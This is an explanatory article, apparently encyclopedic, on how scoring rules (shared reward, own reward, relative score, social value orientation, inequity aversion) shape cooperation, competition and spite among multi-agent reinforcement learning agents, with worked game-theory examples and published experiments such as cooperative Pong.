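# Cooperative and competitive scoring in multi-agent reinforcement learning: shared rewards, zero-sum transfers and the incentive to harm rivals

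## Learning agents, scores and games

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers have applied the method to warehouse robots, trading software, driving and board games. Much of its theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

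In a small example, two agents, A and B, move around a five-by-five grid containing ten tokens. An agent picks up a token by stepping on it and earns one point. At the end, A has seven points and B has three. The obvious choice is to train A to maximize its own score, seven. But the designer could also give both agents the total, ten, or give A its lead of four and B the matching minus four.

Agents on the same map learn different behaviour under different rewards. Suppose one token lies between agents A and B, and B will take it unless A does. If A's reward is its own points, taking the token raises that reward by 1. If the reward is the two agents' total, taking the token makes no difference, because the total grows by 1 whoever takes it. If the reward is A's lead over B, taking the token raises the reward by 2, because A ends up one point ahead instead of one point behind. Now suppose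 A can't reach the token but can block B, so that nobody gets it. Blocking doesn't change A's reward if it is A's own points, lowers it by 1 if it is the total, and raises it by 1 if it is the lead.

An agent's *score* is the points it earns in the environment, before they are combined with other agents' points. Its *reward* is the number the learning algorithm trains it to maximize. A *scoring rule* is the formula that turns all the scores into each agent's reward. Under *own reward*, an agent's score and reward are the same, which is probably why research papers tend to use "reward" for both. Under any other rule they differ, and an agent can raise its reward without changing its score, as in the blocking move.

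### Rewards over time

A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting. It takes in what the agent observes and puts out an action, or a probability for each available action. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward, and since rewards arrive step by step, the algorithm needs some way to add them up. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the standard one, the *discounted return*:

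$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose A has time for only one of two piles. A pile worth 2 lies one step to the left, and a pile worth 3 three steps to the right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left pile has a return of 2 and the right pile a return of $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$, so A should go right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the right pile's return falls to $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$, so A should go left. The discount factor is part of the goal the designer sets, and changing it can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same.

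With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the game stops after any given step, which gives the same sums on average. When an episode (one complete run of the game) ends, every later reward counts as 0 by convention. This is harmless unless rewards are negative, in which case an agent can score higher by ending the episode early.

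How does an agent find a good policy? One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it nudges the estimate toward what just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and $s'$ is the state the agent reaches. Policy-gradient methods don't use a table of estimates. They adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. In both approaches, the reward is the only signal about which outcomes count as good, so the algorithm cannot recover anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward.

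### Markov games

The usual formal model for several agents is the *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set it out, it consists of:

- a set of $N$ agents and a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents together play the *joint action* $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
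- a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

On the token map, a state consists of both agents' positions and the set of remaining tokens. Even this toy example has up to $25 \times 25 \times 2^{10} = 640{,}000$ states. If each agent can move in four directions or stay put, there are 25 joint actions. In many environments, each agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it, and the model includes an observation function that determines which part.

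The subscript on $R_i$ means that each agent has its own reward function. Each function takes the whole joint action as its input, so what B does can affect A's reward even when A does nothing. A scoring rule defines these functions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the points the two agents earn on a step. Own reward sets $R_A = x_A$, a *shared reward* sets $R_A = R_B = x_A + x_B$, and rewarding the lead sets $R_A = x_A - x_B$ and $R_B = x_B - x_A$. These rules create three different games with the same map and moves. The multiplier on the other agent's score, which is 0, 1 or −1 respectively, is the rule's weight on others.

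Researchers sort Markov games into classes by how the reward functions relate:

- In a *common-reward* game all agents receive the same reward on every step: $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$.
- In a *zero-sum* game the agents' rewards add up to zero on every step.
- In a *general-sum* game there is no restriction.

Du and colleagues call the corresponding settings cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. These names are useful but can be slightly misleading, because they describe the agents' rewards rather than their behavior. Agents in a cooperative game can still get in each other's way.

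The classes also overlap. In a zero-sum game with two agents, the agents are directly opposed because whatever one gains, the other loses. With three agents, rewards of +1, +1 and −2 still add up to zero, but they give two of the agents a reason to work together against the third. Football combines the classes by design. The players on a team share one reward, which is the negative of the other team's.

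Own reward, where each agent is scored only on the tokens it collects, can be equivalent to a zero-sum game. If the token map always holds ten tokens and the agents always clear it, A's final score is ten minus B's, and subtracting five from each score makes them sum to zero. Discounting weakens this equivalence slightly, because both agents also do better by collecting sooner. The equivalence no longer holds when the total depends on what the agents do, for instance if tokens grow back only when some are left uncollected, or if a heavy token takes two agents to lift.

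### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

With one agent, the best policy is whichever has the highest expected return. With several, A's best policy depends on B's and B's depends on A's, so "best" needs a new definition. The usual one is the *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash: a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with $J_i$ for agent $i$'s expected return, $\pi_i^*$ for its equilibrium policy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's,

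$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i.$$

A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can be a poor outcome even when the agents' interests coincide completely. Suppose two heavy crates stand at opposite ends of the map and each needs both agents to lift it. Lifting the north crate earns the pair a reward of 10, and lifting the south crate earns them 2. Both going south is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that heads north alone lifts nothing. In two-agent zero-sum games, all equilibria have the same value, and an equilibrium policy guarantees its agent at least that value against any opponent. General-sum games lack these guarantees. They can have many equilibria with very different payoffs, and which one the agents reach may depend on chance events early in learning.

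The best-known general-sum game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has only one equilibrium, which is bad for both players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation around 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The customary payoffs are the dollar amounts that the political scientist Axelrod used in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

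| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The general condition is $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation to defect alone (5), $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and $S$ is the sucker's payoff (0). Many definitions also require $R$ to be at least the average of $T$ and $S$ (2.5 here), so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

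According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. It therefore applies well to learning agents, which normally never see another agent's reward. If B cooperates with probability $q$, A scores an average of $1 + 4q$ by defecting and $3q$ by cooperating. The difference is $1 + q$, so A's experience favors defection by at least one point on average, whatever B's mix of moves.

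This assumes that each agent's score is its own payoff. If each agent's score is instead the sum of both payoffs, an agent whose partner cooperates scores 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting.

It also assumes a single round. If the two players meet repeatedly, with discount factor $\gamma$, each can follow the policy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever", which Nash described in comments on Flood's work. When both follow it, each receives $3/(1-\gamma)$. A player who defects receives 5 once and then 1 per round, or $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating yields at least as much when $\gamma \ge 1/2$, so for sufficiently patient agents cooperation is an equilibrium, although permanent defection remains one too. The cooperative equilibrium disappears if the players know which round is the last. Axelrod explains why: nobody has a reason to cooperate on the last move, so nobody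 has one on the move before it, and so on back to the start. Social dilemmas that unfold over many steps of movement and gathering are more complicated.

### Several learners at once

An equilibrium is a property of finished policies, which agents must reach through training. The simplest way to train them is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, on its own observations, actions and rewards. The algorithm has no model of the other agents, so A's algorithm treats B as part of the environment.

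The trouble is that B is a part of the map that keeps changing. Early in training B wanders at random, and A gets the middle token nine times in ten when it heads that way. Ignoring later tokens, A's estimate for that move settles near 0.9. Then B learns the same route and starts arriving first. A's next attempt brings 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate drops to 0.81, then after another failure to about 0.73. The token hasn't moved. But the same action in the same state now has a different expected result, because the transition function that A faces is the true one averaged over B's policy:

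$$P_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_B} \pi_B(a_B \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B)$$

Every time B's policy $\pi_B$ changes, so does $P_A$. When A responds by going elsewhere, B's estimates go out of date too. This is called *non-stationarity*. For a single agent with finitely many states and actions and a suitable schedule of learning rates, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values, but the proof assumes that the environment's rules don't change, so the guarantee doesn't extend to independent learners. Their policies may still converge, or they may keep cycling as each agent adapts to the other.

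One alternative is to train a single central learner that picks the joint action for all agents. This removes the shifting, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the token map, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have nearly ten million. A central learner also needs a single number to maximize, which a common-reward game provides. In a zero-sum game, the natural candidate is the sum of the agents' rewards, but that is always zero, so the learner has nothing to improve. The shifting can also be useful. Du and colleagues mention an argument that a growing population of learners can push agents out of habits they would otherwise be stuck in, because spots that used to be good become crowded.

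### Scores in training and scores in instructions

The rewards discussed so far are part of a training loop. People use the same terms for a different arrangement, now common with agents built on language models, in which an experimenter writes into the model's instructions that it earns a point for every token and that the highest total wins, then lets it play. No learning algorithm runs, so the model's parameters don't change during the game. In the terms of a Markov game, the stated score belongs with the agent's observations rather than with $R_i$, because it is text in the input, like the description of the map.

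If the model does go after tokens, it does so because earlier training, on other data and other rewards, left it inclined to follow instructions or to play games roughly as people do. A score stated in the instructions has no discount factor unless someone writes one in. The model can misread the score or give it less weight than another instruction. The experimenter can reverse it by editing a sentence, whereas undoing a trained habit takes more training. By contrast, a grid-world agent may never observe its score, because the reward goes to the algorithm that updates the policy, and the policy's only input may be the map.

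Suppose two agents block a rival in the same way. One has played a million games with its lead as the reward, and training reinforced blocking because it increased that lead. The other was only given a one-line instruction about winning. The first agent's behavior is evidence of how a scoring rule affects a learner, while the second's is evidence of how a particular model interprets a sentence. A trained reward and an instruction can also occur together and conflict. For example, a developer might tell a model to maximize its own points while training it on the team's total. The training updates then push up the team's total, whatever the instruction says.

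## How much weight a scoring rule gives to other agents

Shared reward, own reward and relative score are three settings of one formula. For two agents with scores $x_A$ and $x_B$, it reads

$$R_A = x_A + w\,x_B, \qquad R_B = x_B + w\,x_A$$

The *weight on others*, $w$, is how much one point of the other agent's score adds to an agent's reward. It is 1 for a shared reward, 0 for own reward and −1 for relative score (an agent's lead over the other), but it can take other values. At $w = 0.5$, A's reward rises by half a point when B earns a point. At $w = 2$, A's reward rises more when B earns a point than when A does.

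If an action changes A's own score by $a$ and B's score by $b$, it changes A's reward by $a + wb$, so A benefits when $a + wb$ is positive. The same weighting applies over a whole game because a discounted return is a weighted sum of rewards. A's return is therefore its own discounted score plus $w$ times B's.

### The prisoner's dilemma at different weights

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma as the two agents' scores. A's reward is then:

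| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| **A defects** | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

If B cooperates, A gives up 2 points by cooperating (3 instead of 5) and B gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so cooperating is A's better move when $3w > 2$, or $w > 2/3$. If B defects, A gives up only 1 point by cooperating (0 instead of 1) and B gains 4 (5 instead of 1), so cooperating is better when $w > 1/4$. Whatever B does, A's better move is therefore to cooperate when $w > 2/3$ and to defect when $w < 1/4$.

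When $w$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At $w = 0.5$, if the other agent cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating. If the other defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma but Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. It has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which each cooperates with probability $(4w-1)/(1+w)$, which is 2/3 at $w = 0.5$. A middling weight can therefore produce very unequal unweighted scores of 5 and 0, even though their total is only one point below the 6 that mutual cooperation brings.

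At $w = -1$, each agent's reward is $3 - 3 = 0$ when both cooperate and $1 - 1 = 0$ when both defect. Both agents still earn more points by cooperating, but their rewards no longer reflect that gain. Defecting raises A's reward by 5 whatever B does. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a social dilemma, because the agents' rewards are the same whether both defect or both cooperate.

Repetition doesn't rescue cooperation at this weight either. Under own reward, "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever" is an equilibrium once the discount factor $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. With a weight of $w$, for values up to 1/4, the same calculation gives

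$$\gamma \ge \frac{2 - 3w}{4 - w}$$

At $w = 1/4$, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough to sustain cooperation. At $w = -0.5$ the agents need about 0.78, and at $w = -1$ they would need 1, but the discount factor in a discounted game is always below 1. At $w = -1$, future cooperation adds nothing to the other agent's reward, so threatening to withhold it has no effect.

The thresholds 2/3 and 1/4 are specific to these payoffs. In general, they are $(T-R)/(R-S)$ against a cooperator and $(P-S)/(T-P)$ against a defector, and cooperation dominates when $w$ exceeds both. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) approaches the same question through contracts. Each player keeps a share $s$ of its score and gives the rest to the others, and the *self-interest level* is the largest share the players can keep while cooperation remains dominant. With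 two players, $w = (1-s)/s$. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives the other player 3, whatever the other player does. Both thresholds are therefore 1/3, and the self-interest level is 3/4. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is harder by this measure, because its players can keep at most 60 percent of their scores.

Willis and colleagues also show that a player's weights on the others needn't be equal. In one three-player version of their game, each player's cooperation gives 1.5 points to both of the others, and in another it gives 3 points to one particular neighbor. If all players must share equally, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards in both games. If they can choose who gets what, players in the neighbor game can keep 3/4, because each needs a stake only in the player its own move affects. The weight on that player is 1/3,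 as before.

### When harming a rival pays

Suppose A can pay a cost $c$ to lower B's score by $h$, with no other effect. A's reward changes by $-c - wh$, which is positive only when

$$w < -\frac{c}{h}$$

This is the *harm condition*. It never holds under own reward or a shared reward if $c$ is above zero. Under relative score, it holds whenever the rival loses more reward than the attacker does. If the attack doesn't reduce the attacker's own reward, as can be true of blocking a token, any negative weight on the rival's reward satisfies the condition.

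*Spite* is giving up some of one's own score to lower another agent's. An agent trained only on its own points may still push a rival away from a pile of tokens in order to collect them. This attack raises the agent's own score, so the agent has reason to do it even at $w = 0$. Seeing one agent hurt another therefore doesn't establish that the attacker's reward contains a negative weight.

The threshold can lie very close to zero. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses two grid-world games in which players earn a point per apple and can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In a two-player game, firing would be worthwhile at any weight below −0.02. With several rivals and a weight on their average score, hitting one of them counts for less. Agents trained with purely selfish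 preferences fired often at the start, when they acted almost at random, but quickly learned to stop, as expected from the harm condition at a weight of zero.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists had a version of $w$ long before machine-learning researchers did. *Social value orientation* describes how a person trades off their own outcome against other people's, and it is usually written as an angle $\theta$. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turn it into a scoring rule:

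$$R_A = x_A \cos\theta + \bar{x}_{\text{others}} \sin\theta$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{others}}$ is the other agents' average score. Dividing by $\cos\theta$ changes the scale of the reward but not which policy is best, and leaves $x_A + \bar{x}_{\text{others}} \tan\theta$. So for two agents $w = \tan\theta$. An angle of 0° is own reward, 45° is a shared reward, and −45° is relative score. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma become about 14° and 34°. At 90° the agent's own score drops out entirely, and no finite $w$ corresponds to it. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same formula to costs and keeps the angle between −90° and 90°, since beyond that range a player would be trying to raise its own cost.

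Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents, at angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, in a spatial prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Players walk around collecting green (cooperative) and red (defecting) resources. When one hits another with an interaction beam, the mix each is carrying determines their payoffs. In terms of $w$, the four angles are −0.27, 0, 1.73 and 3.73, so the formula predicts two defectors and two cooperators. The agents learned unconditional strategies, either cooperating or defecting, and those with higher angles cooperated more. These results support the formula but don't test it severely, because none of the angles lies between 14° and 34°, where its prediction is least obvious.

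They also tried a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 points, cooperating alone gives 0 and defecting always gives 2. No weight makes cooperation dominant, because A loses 2 points by cooperating with a defector and B gains nothing. But a higher $w$ lowers how likely B must be to cooperate before A does better by cooperating too. That probability is $1/(2+2w)$, or 50 percent at 0° and about 18 percent at 60°. In the experiment, selfish agents learned to defect, while the agents with different angles included both cooperators and defectors.

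A five-player game in the same study comes close to testing the harm condition. An agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points, freezes for 15 steps, and destroys each red mushroom on the map with probability 1/4. Each red mushroom is worth one point to whoever eats it. Agents with low or negative angles ate the orange ones. At −15°, eating one is worthwhile if the four rivals lose at least about 0.37 points each on average, or 1.5 red mushrooms in total, before counting any points the eater itself misses. At 0°, the harm condition gives no reason to eat one.

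The angle means different things in different papers. McKee and colleagues, who brought social value orientation into this kind of multi-agent learning, treat it as a target. They compute the angle of the actual split, $\arctan(\bar{x}_{\text{others}}/x_A)$, and subtract a penalty from the agent's own score in proportion to how far that angle is from the target. For example, if an agent with a target of 45° has 3 points and the others' average rises from 3 to 5, the actual angle rises from 45° to 59° and the agent's reward falls. Under the linear rule with $\theta = 45°$, its reward would rise. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) calls the linear rule the vector-projection approach to distinguish it from the penalty.

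McKee and colleagues used the penalty version to train populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. Apples in HarvestPatch regrow only if the players leave some in the patch. In Cleanup, they grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The table gives the group's average total score and an equality measure that is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent takes everything.

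| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists did well in total, but their rewards were very unequal. Apples only count if somebody eats them, and in a group where every agent aims for the others to have everything, a few agents ate them while the rest abstained or cleaned. Mixed populations avoided this, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much. The comparison with the 45° groups is less reliable, because McKee and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by trying several values on all-altruist populations and keeping the best, so the setting may have suited altruists.

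### Pong with an adjustable reward for scoring

An earlier experiment moved two agents from competition to cooperation in nine steps. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues gave each paddle in the video game Pong its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces Q-learning's table of estimates. The network's input was the raw screen image, and its output was one of four actions: move up, move down, stand still, or fire, which launches the ball. An agent that let the ball past always received −1. The agent that scored received $\rho$ (rho), which Tampuu and colleagues varied from 1 to −1. At $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary Pong. At $\rho = -1$ both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

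Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps and then played ten test games to 21 points. In the table, paddle-bounces measure the length of a rally, wall-bounces show how often the agents hit the ball at an angle, and serving time is the number of frames after a point before the ball is back in play.

| $\rho$ | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
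|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 ± 40 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 ± 39 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 ± 41 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 ± 39 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 ± 101 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 ± 100 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 ± 99 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 ± 302 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 ± 139 |

At $\rho = -1$ the agents sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely. Both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. The edge helped because a random move there could knock a paddle off course in only one direction. The agents didn't reach this position in every exchange, so the spread around the average of 654.66 was enormous. That spread comes from ten games by the same trained pair, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

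In the table, rallies get shorter as $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0, recover slightly, and then jump from about 6 bounces to about 410 between −0.5 and −0.75. This doesn't really match *How friendly is your AI?*, the team's plain-language account on Robohub, which describes the change from competition to collaboration as smooth. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the study, explains why a mild penalty for scoring might not be enough. Whenever $\rho$ is between −1 and 0, the best outcome for both agents is an endless rally. But if they aren't skilled enough to sustain one, one of them will eventually miss. At $\rho = -0.25$, an agent loses a quarter of a point for scoring and a whole point for conceding, so both keep trying to score.

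The dip around $\rho = 0$ may partly reflect weaker training signals, since scoring brings no reward when $\rho = 0$. The 2017 version rescales the rewards so that their absolute values add up to the same amount under every rule.

The scoring rule also affected how long agents waited to serve. After a point, the agent that scored has to fire to restart play. Agents in the test games took a random action 1 percent of the time, and one action in four is "fire", so an agent that never chose to serve would still launch the ball once per 400 frames on average. At $\rho = 1$ agents served after 114 frames, but for every $\rho$ of 0 or less the average was around 400 or above, which means these agents had stopped choosing to serve. They had a mild exit incentive, because with no positive reward available, a new rally could only lower their reward, while waiting carried no penalty.

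For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the serving times are a little puzzling. Two equally good players can each expect a negative reward of $(\rho - 1)/2$ from a rally, yet they served sooner than chance. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can still be worthwhile at particular moments, such as when the opponent is badly placed. Overoptimism could also explain the early serving. In ordinary Pong, the networks predicted future rewards of around 0.5 in most situations, although evenly matched players should expect about 0.

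### Why the Pong parameter is not a weight on others

The parameter $\rho$ differs from the weight $w$, because no value of $w$ rewards a long rally in ordinary Pong. The game's score is already zero-sum, with +1 for the agent that scores and −1 for the one that concedes, so the formula gives them $1 - w$ and $-(1 - w)$. At $w = 0.5$ the game is the same, with rewards half as large. At $w = 1$ both rewards are always 0, so the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. Above 1 the signs flip, and each agent gains by missing the ball.

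A cooperative Pong therefore needs a new score. The simplest one drops the point for scoring and keeps the −1 for a miss. If each agent's own score works this way, a miss by B gives B −1 and gives A $-w$, which is Tampuu and colleagues' rule with $\rho = -w$. Shared reward is then $\rho = -1$, own reward is $\rho = 0$, and relative score, as in ordinary Pong, is $\rho = 1$. The harm condition also fits, because getting the ball past a rival lowers the rival's score by 1 and leaves the agent's own score unchanged, which raises the agent's reward for any negative $w$, meaning any positive $\rho$.

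Whether a game is cooperative therefore depends on both $w$ and the score it multiplies. Pooling gives agents a reason to cooperate when their actions can change the total score, as with apples that regrow or with misses, but not when points only move from one agent to another.

### How much sharing is enough

In long games with many agents, nobody can read the threshold for cooperation off a payoff table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its score and splits the rest equally among the others, so the weight on each other agent is

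$$w = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}$$

With seven agents, a fully shared reward means $s = 1/7$. Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time, until the agents had learned selfish habits. They then lowered $s$ in steps and continued training to find the largest $s$ at which the group did about as well as at its best. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because a weight that can only preserve existing cooperation won't pass.

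In Commons Harvest, a game of regrowing apple patches, the group's total was 295 at $w = 1/3$ and 540 at $w = 0.4$. Further sharing didn't improve it. In Clean Up, another version of the river game, the total peaked at 4,613 with $w = 0.5$. Willis and colleagues count the total of 4,173 at $w = 0.4$ as worse because its p-value was 0.06, below their cutoff of 0.1, so the threshold is 0.5. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the threshold in Clean Up would also be 0.4.

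When Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had only ever played alone, partial sharing at these thresholds beat a full team reward in both games. They suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward still depends mostly on its own actions. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, also mixed individual and team rewards, using a parameter called "team spirit". Sharing didn't help in Willis and colleagues' third game, built around mushrooms, which turned out not to be a social dilemma. The group did best when one agent defected, and even selfish agents gained in the long run from eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because doing so made more of them grow.

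Giving more weight to other agents' rewards doesn't guarantee that the agents share the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. In all ten runs with equally pooled rewards, and all ten in which each agent received only its own reward, one agent ended up cleaning while the other only picked apples. The pairs with pooled rewards earned more (0.18 apples per step against 0.12), but pairs trained on a different rule earned 0.31, and both agents cleaned in nine of their ten runs.

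That rule, for positive scores, is

$$R_A = \left(\alpha\, x_A^{k} + (1-\alpha)\, x_B^{k}\right)^{1/k}$$

With $k = 1$, it is the linear rule with $w = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, apart from scale. A smaller $k$ favors equal splits. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, a 3–3 split is worth 3 and a 6–0 split only 1.5, whereas the linear rule values them equally. Wei and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1, which corresponds to raising $w$ from about 0.1 to 9. The agents cleaned more as the weight rose, but at the highest weight both the work and the apples were again divided very unequally.

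### Weights that change with the score

*Inequity aversion*, an idea borrowed from economics, penalizes an agent for being behind the others or ahead of them. With two agents, A and B, the sign of A's weight on B depends on whether A is ahead or behind. When A is ahead, it loses $\beta$ for each point of its lead. Its reward is $x_A - \beta(x_A - x_B)$, which is $(1-\beta)x_A + \beta x_B$, so $w = \beta/(1-\beta)$. When A is behind, it loses $\alpha$ for each point of the gap, and the same steps give $w = -\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 1$, A's weight on B is 1/3 while ahead and −1/2 while behind.

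*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes the matching behavior, in which aversion to being ahead leads agents to share work such as cleaning, and aversion to being behind gives them a reason to fire beams at agents that take more. A beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits easily meets the harm condition at $w = -1/2$. In practice, the rule compares running totals of recent points, because a single step is a poor guide to who is ahead.

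All these rules require the other agents' scores. A designer can supply them in a simulation, but different car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to share their cars' scores. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent observe what the others see and do during training, but not what they earn. Each agent learns to predict its own points and uses that model to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose points by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that had the true scores. In Commons Harvest, agents with the true scores earned a higher total, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The method depends on all agents earning points for the same things. Otherwise, each agent is weighting its own valuation of another's situation, which may be quite different from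 the other's score.

Researchers have used $w$ both to describe and to shape the behavior of language models. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models the agents' choices as if they maximized their own payoff, plus a weighted term for the other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting very differently from them. The agents can't see each other's payoffs, so they estimate them by assuming that the others are like themselves, much as Mohamed and colleagues' agents do. The fitted weight shifts over the rounds. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) instead gives models a social value orientation to act on, and reports that this brings their play closer to people's in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting it continue for larger stakes.

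## Shared rewards: common purpose, free-riding and credit

Under a shared reward, both agents' rewards rise and fall with the total, so if A blocks B from getting a token, both lose equally. Taking something from B raises A's reward only if A's score rises by more than B's falls, in which case B's reward rises too. Since the agents rank every outcome the same way, neither gains from threatening or punishing the other. A shared reward can also favor an agent that gets itself killed, if its death raises the team's total.

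The best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium. Let $J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ be the agents' shared expected return, and let $\pi^*$ be a joint policy that maximizes it. If one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, the result is another joint policy, and its return can't exceed the maximum. So the agent gains nothing by changing.

Pooling rewards also prevents agents from cycling through policies, as they might in rock-paper-scissors, if they take turns revising their policies and each makes only changes that raise its own return. Every such change raises everyone's return, so the agents can never come back to an earlier joint policy. With finitely many policies, they must eventually stop. They stop when no single agent can improve the return alone, which isn't necessarily at the best joint policy.

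Some designers give each agent the team's total reward, and others give the average. Dividing by team size changes the scale of the rewards but not which policy is best, as long as the pool includes all the agents' rewards and penalties. Du and colleagues give the example of footballers who want their team to win but also receive a bonus for each goal they personally score. A player may then shoot when a pass would be better for the team. Individual penalties have a similar effect. If ten agents split their tokens equally but each loses reward for the fuel it uses, their rewards differ and the proof no longer applies. Papers often call this arrangement a shared reward too, although it can be a social dilemma.

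### Settling for a worse equilibrium

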